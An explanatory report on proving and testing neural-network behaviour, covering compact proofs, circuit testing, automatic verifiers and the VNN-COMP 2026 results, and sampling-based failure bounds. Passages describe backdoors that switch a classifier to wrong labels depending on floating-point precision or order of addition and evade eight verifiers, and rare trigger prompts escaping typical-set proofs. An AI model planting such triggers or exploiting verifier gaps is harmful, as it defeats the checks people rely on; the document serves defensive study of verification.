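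The signs don't all agree, and multiplying out the matrices confirms this. Gross told Filan that this would be feasible even for large networks if they only multiplied matrices. Real networks put nonlinear steps such as ReLUs between the matrices, so a proof has to consider the different ways those steps can combine, which can take as much computation as running the inputs. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise cancels.

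Gross and Filan discussed several remedies in the same interview. One is to train the network a little further to shrink the useless noise, but this can't remove activity that is noise for one purpose and essential for another. For those cases, Gross suggested rearranging the network so that the interference has a systematic pattern that can be bounded with little compute. Filan proposed computing a random selection of entries in the product and inferring the size of the others. Gross thought this promising but had not worked out what bounds it would give, and any guarantee would hold only with high probability. A more radical relaxation replaces the proof with a mechanistic estimate, which assumes typical behaviour where no one can prove anything.

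The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the 151 transformers, favours that last route. In its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross was more hopeful and said he had not met an obstacle that looked fundamental. The published bounds don't settle the disagreement because they all concern very small networks.

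### Compact proofs for other networks

The largest-number networks have no layer of ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has one, a Pizza network for addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had run every pair of inputs to establish what its 512 neurons compute. Yip and colleagues sought an explanation of why the neurons compute this, so that running every pair would be unnecessary.

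They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and with infinitely many neurons the total would be exactly

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $k$ is one of the network's frequencies, written $w$ earlier. The right-hand side is proportional to the Pizza score without its extra factor. With finitely many rectangles there is some error, but the part of the curve that matters never has a slope steeper than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how large the error can get. That limit is the same for every pair of inputs, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

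Across the network's four main frequencies, the proven error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct value, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. A bound of 100% would be worthless, so this one is informative, but only slightly. The bound is loose because the errors partly cancel where rectangles crowd together in one place and thin out next to it, and Yip and colleagues have no fast way to account for that cancellation. Their result also applies only to the output of one layer and does not bound how often the whole network is right.

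Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to judge between explanations. Their networks receive two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier papers gave conflicting explanations of the same networks. According to one, the network turns reorderings into matrices and multiplies them. According to the other, each neuron sorts the reorderings into families, called cosets, and the neurons together rule out wrong answers.

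Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. The neurons are organised around small sets of vectors, and applying a reordering only shuffles the vectors within a set. If a network followed this scheme perfectly, the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one would be the same for all 14,400 pairs, so a single run would reveal it. Their procedure works like this:

1. It builds an idealised network from the explanation.
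2. It runs that network once to find the margin.
3. For each pair, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts a pair as correct if the margin exceeds that distance.

The procedure doesn't assume that the explanation is true. A false explanation makes the idealised network a bad match, which increases the distances and lowers the bound. This matters if an AI system is to write the explanations. Gross told Filan that a proof gives such a system a target it can't reach by cheating.

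On 100 trained networks, running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an accuracy of 100%. The new procedure took 0.75 seconds and proved a lower bound of 50.4% on average. About half the networks got a bound close to 100%, and the others got 0%. Inspection showed that 55 of the networks fitted the explanation, and their mean bound was 91.7%. Many of the networks whose proofs failed visibly departed from it, for example by missing some combinations of neurons. Saving a second and a half has no practical use, but the failed proofs led the researchers to networks they had misunderstood.

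A procedure based on the coset explanation proved nothing for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because the coset patterns are present in all their networks and some of the choices made in turning the informal explanation into a procedure may have been needlessly pessimistic. A bad bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right proof, although a good bound is still strong evidence for an explanation.

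Later work has aimed to make such proofs easier to obtain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation of a network's internals, lists a forthcoming paper by Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Jason Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. This approach changes the network to suit the proof, rather than the reverse, so any resulting guarantee would cover the altered network and not the original.

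Gross also described a project to generate proofs almost automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe activity at all of a network's layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof would first calculate the original network's accuracy as if that description were perfect, then bound the description's errors. It would follow each feature through the network and check how much pairs of features interfere, which would avoid handling each input separately. The work would grow with the square of the number of features. Where three or more features interact, the bound would be loose unless the proof also checked triples, which would make the proof longer.

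### Proving the bound on typical inputs

An average-case claim does not require a proof about every input. Suppose a set $T$ contains an input drawn from $D$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and a proof shows that the network is right on at least a fraction $b$ of the inputs in $T$, weighted by $D$. Even if the network fails on everything outside $T$, its accuracy is at least

$$(1-\delta)\,b.$$

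The sub-cubic proofs already do something similar when they write off sequences with a close runner-up. For text, the reduction could be far greater, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose each token of real text were about as hard to predict as a fair choice among 32 options. There would then be roughly $32^{10}$, or $10^{15}$, typical ten-token prompts, compared with $10^{47}$ possible ones. Enumerating the typical prompts at a million a second would still take 36 years, and there would be about $10^{150}$ typical prompts of a hundred tokens. A typical set therefore reduces the number of inputs a proof must cover, but a proof is still needed because there are too many to run one by one.

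It also introduces two weaknesses. First, $\delta$ would have to be estimated by sampling, because no one has a formula for the distribution of real text, so the proof would be only as reliable as the sample. Second, the set leaves out the inputs that nobody expects. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger that makes the network misbehave, $T$ can exclude all such prompts, which loosens the bound by only one millionth. That is acceptable for an average-case claim, but the proof no longer covers every input.

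### Testing an explanation on samples

Most explanations of neural networks are never turned into proofs. Researchers usually propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they believe produces the behavior being explained, and test it on sampled inputs. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is a systematic version of this test. If an explanation implies that two inputs are interchangeable at some point inside the network, the tester runs the network on one input and replaces its internal values at that point with those from the other. If the explanation is correct, performance should hardly change.

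Such a test needs only ordinary runs of the network, so it works at sizes where no one can write a compact proof. But its result is an average over a sample. The sample may miss rare inputs, and the average can mask a few large errors among many small ones. Searching for the inputs on which the circuit and the network differ most avoids the averaging, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that no such inputs exist.

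Interventions on a network's internal values can favour a wrong explanation. Such interventions had supported the coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction. The researchers conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it, which makes them a useful complement to proofs.

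In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much sampling misses for small image networks. They searched for circuits whose scores stay within a set tolerance of the full network's scores. One version of the search checked the tolerance on sampled images, while the other used an automatic verifier to check it over the whole region of slightly altered images around each sample. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input so that the verifier could bound the difference between the two outputs.

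| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Search time, sampled | Search time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held over the whole region, by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling. For the handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 components, compared with 12.6. So the search that used sampling discarded a few components that mattered only on images outside the sample.

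A circuit test also depends on what replaces the discarded components, commonly zero or their average value. When Hadad and colleagues allowed every value those components could take in the region, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the common replacements still passed.

A circuit can pass an obvious test for superfluous components and still contain some. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with exclusive or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, leaving $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the answer, so each looks necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ changes nothing. Checking every combination of removals would catch this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

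These guarantees are local and concern whether the circuit matches the network. If the network mislabels a traffic sign, a faithful circuit will mislabel it too. The guarantees also depend on the verifier, which accounts for almost all of the extra time. Hadad and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by what current verifiers can handle.

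## How far do automatic verifiers reach?

Somebody had to work out how a network functions before writing any of the compact proofs above. An automatic verifier takes a network and a property and searches for a proof without that explanation, by working with a whole region of inputs at once.

### Pushing a region through a network

Suppose we want to prove that the tiny network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never outputs more than 1.5 for any real $x$ from −1 to 1. No finite number of runs can prove this, but a verifier can track the range of values that each part of the network can take, using a method called interval bound propagation. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so both ReLUs lie in $[0,1]$ and their sum lies in $[0,2]$. This range is valid because it contains every output, but it is too wide to prove the property.

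An output of 2 would need both ReLUs to equal 1, so $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals do not account for the fact that the two ReLUs share an input. Splitting the region at 0 recovers enough of this information to prove the property. If $x$ is in $[-1,0]$, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is in $[0,1]$, so the sum is in $[0,1]$. If $x$ is in $[0,1]$, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is in $[0,1]$, so the sum again cannot exceed 1.

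Another way to keep the information is to bound each ReLU by a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed number. Over $[-1,1]$, a ReLU never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\tfrac{1+x}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\tfrac{1-x}{2}.$$

When we add these, $x$ cancels and the sum is at most 1, with no splitting. Most leading verifiers carry such bounds through the network layer by layer. They also need a line below each ReLU, and any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid one. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, adjusts those slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. Each line still lies slightly away from the ReLU somewhere, and these gaps accumulate in a deep network, so splitting remains necessary.

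Alternating the two steps gives branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds for the region. If they prove the property, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles it, split the region and start again on each piece.

The verifier can split the inputs, as above, or split on a neuron. A ReLU is stable over a region if its input never changes sign there. It then either passes its input through or outputs zero, and both are linear, so the verifier only needs to split on unstable ReLUs. Once it has fixed the sign of each one's input, the network is linear on that piece, and linear programming gives an exact answer. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there are at most $2^k$ pieces, so the method is complete if the arithmetic is exact. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network, the limit is about $2\times10^{90}$,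 but good bounds usually let the verifier rule out nearly all the pieces without examining each one.

Constraint solving starts from a different description of the same problem. The verifier writes down the network and the opposite of the property as a set of equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the property holds. A ReLU $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, becomes

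$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le uz,\quad y\le x-l(1-z),\quad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $z=1$ forces $y=x$, and setting $z=0$ forces $y=0$. The solver has to try values of $z$, which amounts to splitting on the neuron, and it gets $l$ and $u$ from bound propagation, so the two approaches are easy to combine. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also uses a technique from logic solvers. It records each combination of signs that leads to a contradiction so that it never tries that combination again.

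### Why nobody has a fast method for every case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that someone given the right signs for the ReLUs can quickly confirm a counterexample by linear programming. It also means that a method that found counterexamples quickly in every case would quickly solve a large family of other problems. Nobody has a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

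The second part follows because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" all true at once. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, turn such puzzles into networks to use as test problems. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes the neuron

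$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c),$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when no clause is false.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to one half would satisfy that neuron without solving the puzzle. The network therefore also computes $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1. If a verifier can determine whether the first output ever reaches 1 while all these extra terms are zero, it has solved the puzzle. Manino and colleagues point out that the 2017 proof used a faulty condition for this step, one that every number between 0 and 1 satisfies, but the theorem still holds with their corrected proof.

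NP-completeness describes only the worst case, so how long a verifier takes on the networks people train has to be measured.

### The 2026 competition

The main source of such measurements is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking of seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen tools from eleven teams.

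The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and giving no verdict scores 0, so a tool that guesses gains only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. Problems are grouped into benchmarks of related problems, and the organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

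| Tool | Score | Problems settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

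α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. Vibecheck, in second place, is the work of Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The top three tools all settled all 186 problems on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a limit of under two minutes each. When researchers first posed those problems, some took days and some never finished. (They concern the networks with real-valued inputs, whereas enumeration had covered a rounded version.) On 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, four tools settled every one.

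SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the other tools' more elaborate methods are mostly needed to prove that no counterexample exists. The logic puzzles showed the same pattern. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, solved all 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable.

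The winner's 93.8% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network picked from industry. The people who propose benchmarks choose the networks, often shrink or modify them, and sometimes remove the easy problems. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and many tune their tools to each benchmark.

### Wrong verdicts

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verdict that a property holds comes with nothing as easy to check. The competition organisers penalise a tool for such a verdict if another tool produces a valid counterexample, but a false verdict earns full points if no tool finds one.

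One result from 2026 deserves suspicion for this reason. A tool called Act got credit for proving all 200 problems on a benchmark of small vision transformers, in about a second each. The overall winner proved 123 of them, taking up to 100 seconds each. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed almost every image for which they could find a counterexample, so they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. Act also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its verdicts on this benchmark may all be correct, but the competition had almost no way to detect wrong ones.

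The same team designed SoundnessBench to close this gap. Some of its 60 problems have a planted counterexample that standard search methods are unlikely to find, so an unsound tool is more likely to be detected. Vibecheck proved 14 properties, found 39 counterexamples and made no errors. α,β-CROWN settled 59 problems and received its only penalty of the competition on the remaining one. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. PyRAT proved the same 14 properties as Vibecheck but found only seven counterexamples and left the rest open.

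The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not always mean a false proof. Agate, which finished last with 955 penalties, had a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it produced.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is a black-box tester. It samples inputs, searches from the most promising ones for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no counterexample. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. The scoring rule can still reward a correct guess as much as a proof. SobolBox got credit for 204 of these verdicts and received two penalties in all, a success rate well above the 15 in 16 it needed to gain points.

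As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set the long-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The winning verifier did better on the competition's largest network than on the vision transformers, even though the largest network has almost 2,000 times as many parameters (weights and similar trained numbers).

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Result for α,β-CROWN |
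|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, labels photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all pixels of a given photograph | 18 of 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel of a given image shifts by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | 6 proved and 6 refuted, of 12 |
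| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | shells around the target state | 68 proved and 12 refuted, of 80 |

Each VGG16 problem is a local property, which concerns only small changes to one photograph. Such changes leave most ReLUs stable, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split on, however many parameters the network has. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took under half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The proofs cover small changes to a few photographs and don't establish how the network labels any others.

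The transformers are harder to verify partly because their proposers discarded images that a simple bound could settle. Their architecture also makes verification harder, because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic bounds such products loosely. If $x$ is in $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic puts $x\cdot x$ in $[-1,1]$, although a square is never negative. Fixing the signs of neurons doesn't make a product linear, so a verifier can keep splitting without ever reaching a piece it can solve exactly. These networks have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step, which adjusts the scale of the numbers between layers, with one that is easier to verify.

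The safety certificates are networks that mark which states of a system, such as a vehicle under automatic control, are safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked set. Because this property is global, it covers a wide region, over which many ReLUs are unstable. Splitting the inputs still works because the networks have at most six of them. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 pieces, while doing the same for all 3,072 inputs of a vision transformer would give about $10^{925}$.

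Automatic verifiers can fail even on networks with few inputs and few parameters. The drone networks, with 275 parameters, were too hard for eleven of the thirteen tools. PyRAT, which ranked third overall, proved none of the 68 properties that hold.

How a network is written can affect whether a verifier succeeds, even when the function stays the same. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but exactly the same outputs. On a benchmark of 120 problems that included rewritten networks, the top two tools settled all of them, while NeuralSAT settled 90% and PyRAT 78%. Another benchmark consists of traffic-sign networks that round internal values to +1 or −1. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the benchmark's 45 problems, and no tool proved any property.

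Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the right label and a verifier proves that it keeps that label over the whole region.

| Pixel change allowed | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 s |
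|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The larger region was easier for the verifier because training for it had produced a less accurate but better-behaved network. The wide network for 2/255 is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is lower, partly because of images the verifier could not settle. For classifiers that no verifier can handle, randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee about an averaged version of the network.

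### Counting the failures

Branch-and-bound can also measure how often a property fails, if it continues after the first counterexample. The verifier sorts regions into those where every input passes, those where every input fails, and mixed ones, and splits only the mixed ones.

We can tighten the tiny network's property to require an output of at most 0.75. After splits at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the middle half of the inputs provably passes and the outer half is still undecided, so between 0 and 50% of the inputs fail. Splitting again at −0.75 and 0.75 settles the rest and shows that exactly 25% fail.

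*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* applies this procedure to real networks with a stated input distribution. The procedure narrows a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability until they are close enough. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops it and, unlike an estimate from samples, don't depend on random draws.

Exact counting takes more computation than finding one counterexample because the verifier must resolve the whole boundary between passing and failing inputs, rather than reach a single failing point. With one input variable, that boundary is a few points. With five variables and a grid of 1,000 steps along each, it can pass through something like $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, cells. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that exact counting is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions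 that can each be checked quickly. Computer scientists generally believe these problems are harder than finding a single solution.

The same paper offers a randomised method that needs less computation. It repeatedly halves the region, keeping one half at random each time, and counts the failures exactly in the small piece that remains. After $s$ halvings, multiplying that count by $2^s$ gives an estimate that is right on average, though any single estimate may be far off. An estimate that is right on average can be more than twice the true count at most half the time, so half the estimate is a valid lower bound at least half the time. If a program does this seven times and keeps the smallest result, that result is too high only if all seven were, which has a probability of at most $1/2^7$, or under 1%. The violation rate of 2.35% mentioned earlier for one aircraft network is a lower bound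 of this kind. Such a bound holds with a stated level of confidence, not certainty, and it can be far below the true count if the failures cluster in pieces that the method rarely keeps.

### Words, boxes and unbounded text

Verifiers need a region of inputs to check. For images, a small region is easy to define because pixels can change slightly, but words can't. Robin Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define the region by a list of similar words that may replace each word in a text. If each word of a 100-word film review has five alternatives, the region contains $6^{100}$, or about $10^{78}$, versions of the review.

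Networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For each position in the review, a verifier can compute the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and its alternatives. One hundred boxes then cover all $10^{78}$ versions, and the verifier can use interval bounds to propagate them through the network together. The bounds are useful only if the network was trained to keep them tight, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs that way. On film reviews, their networks were right 75% of the time when a search program chose the most damaging substitutions it could find, compared with 8% for ordinary training. The certificates cover only the listed substitutions, not an added word or a reordered sentence, though a reader would consider either change insignificant.

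The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, uses boxes around whole sentences. Its networks do small but important jobs, such as recognising that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generate variants of a sentence by misspelling it, swapping words or having a language model rephrase it. A separate large network turns each variant into a point with 30 coordinates, and the tools check the smallest box containing those points. The network under test has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The top two tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

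A box only loosely matches the sentences it is meant to represent. Most points in it are not the vector of any sentence, so a counterexample may correspond to nothing a user could type. The vector of a new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the large network that produces the vectors.

None of the 24 main benchmarks involves a network that generates text, and there is also a theoretical limit on verifying such networks. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange prove that it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts any input when inputs can be arbitrarily long and the arithmetic is exact. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer. Roughly speaking, a long enough input can encode a proposed solution to a puzzle of unlimited size, and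 the transformer can use attention to check it. A verifier that could always determine whether some input passes the check could also determine whether the puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do for some families of puzzles.

This result does not apply to real transformers, because they use numbers of fixed precision, which makes the problem decidable. But the same paper proves that the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that solving it provably takes exponential time even for an algorithm that always guesses correctly. Capping the prompt length also makes the problem decidable, since one could in principle check every prompt, but there are far too many to check in practice. So computing time is the limit on verifying today's language models, and the undecidability result mainly rules out a general method that works for prompts of any length.

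### The program that runs

Like the compact proofs, the proofs that most verifiers produce concern exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. So

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1.$$

The two sums are the same on paper, and in 64-bit arithmetic both give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this discrepancy into an attack. They added neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums of this kind from constant values, and an unexpected result switches the classifier to wrong labels. The trigger therefore depends on how the machine adds, whatever the image. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

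Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of the 2026 winner. Every configuration missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. All ten caught the easiest of those three, and four caught the middle one. The team attributes the four successes to lucky details of the verifiers' own arithmetic.

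Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards gives bounds that are certain to contain the exact real-number result. They are also certain to contain the deployed program's result if the program adds in the same order and with the same precision. But graphics chips split a sum among many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that if every order is possible, bounds computed in one order can miss the result of another. Sorting the terms by size first doesn't help either.

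The attack is deliberate sabotage by someone who knows where the network will run, and it doesn't show that networks that nobody has tampered with often fail this way. The hardest backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments the authors tried. They still expect a verifier to catch it, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. They also cite other researchers who produced misclassifications just by changing that order.

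A verifier can already guard against rounding error by requiring the proven margin to exceed a bound on the error over all possible orders of addition, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did for their hand-written weights. This bound is roughly the number of additions, times the relative rounding error of one addition, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The requirement would expose the backdoors, because a sum that contains $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ has a very large possible error. For an ordinary network, it would loosen every bound and leave some true properties unproved. Where the order of addition is fixed and known, a verifier can follow it exactly and avoid that loss.

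The competition's organisers had a milder form of the problem. Their earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the constraints to within a small tolerance. This could turn a true property into a false one, so two tools could give opposite verdicts and both be right. In 2026 the input had to meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of one software library on an ordinary processor. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned full points, but it no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since a borderline case might give a different result on another machine.

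Verifiers can also check the program code itself, with its actual number format and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each problem in advance. For functions of one 32-bit number, they found the answer by running the function on every possible input.

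Those runs alone found unexpected failures in 32-bit arithmetic. SoftSign, a simple function that some networks use in place of ReLU, should never decrease as its input grows, but its computed value drops from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at an input about three millionths larger. Of 58 textbook properties of functions such as the sine and the logarithm, 16 fail in the same way.

On average, the software verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the 912 programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. But most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. For now, proofs about a network's real code are feasible only for very small networks, so engineers working with large ones have to rely on proofs about an idealised version.

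Enumeration and sampling avoid that choice because they run the deployed program, including its rounding. But their results apply only to the conditions of those runs. On one graphics chip, with the same software throughout, the digit classifier with the easiest backdoor labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly when it received them ten at a time, and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

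## What does a sample without failures show?

Sampling doesn't require a list of inputs or knowledge of the weights, so it works on any network an engineer can run, including the largest language models. A random sample often contains no failures. Such a result limits how large the failure probability is likely to be, though the probability may still be above zero.

### Three divided by the number of runs

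Suppose the failure probability under a distribution $D$ is $p$, and the engineer draws $n$ inputs from $D$ independently. Each run passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure probability were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. After $n$ clean runs, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most about $3/n$.

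The 95% describes the method, not the particular network. An engineer who always uses this method will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. To say that this network's failure probability has a 95% chance of being under the bound, the engineer would also need some view of how likely different values of $p$ were before the test.

| Clean runs | Failure probability is at most | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
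|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are useful for checking what a sample without failures shows, because their true accuracy is known. At their average accuracy of 99.92%, a network fails on about 13,400 of the 16.8 million sequences. The chance that it makes no mistake on 1,000 random sequences is $0.9992^{1000}$, or about 45%, so a clean sample of that size doesn't prove that a network is perfect. After 1,000 clean runs, the $3/n$ bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or about 50,000 sequences. At 99.92% accuracy, it would take about 3,700 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

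### Why the size of the input space drops out

The formula contains $n$ but not the number of possible inputs, $N$. Three thousand runs without a failure give the same bound for the 12,769 pairs of modular addition as for the $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, so sampling remains possible even when there are far too many inputs to enumerate.

The bound applies to a proportion, so it can still allow a very large number of failures. If all ten-token prompts were equally likely, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean $10^{44}$ failing prompts. To support the claim that no input fails, the bound has to be below $1/N$ when all $N$ inputs are equally likely, which takes about $3N$ random runs without a failure. For modular addition, that is about 38,000 runs, and the result holds with only 95% confidence. Testing each of the 12,769 inputs once would settle the claim with certainty.

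Estimating the number of failures to within a given factor of the true number is hard for the same reason. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) show in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that no sampling method can do this quickly for every network, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Sampling can quickly show that a failure rate is under 0.1%, but not whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

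### Samples with some failures

If $k$ of the $n$ runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. The upper bound $\bar p$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With 3,000 runs, the upper bound is 0.16% after one failure, 0.35% after five and 0.56% after ten. The mirror-image calculation gives a lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the common two-sided version, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower bounds. A sample without failures then gives an upper bound of about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

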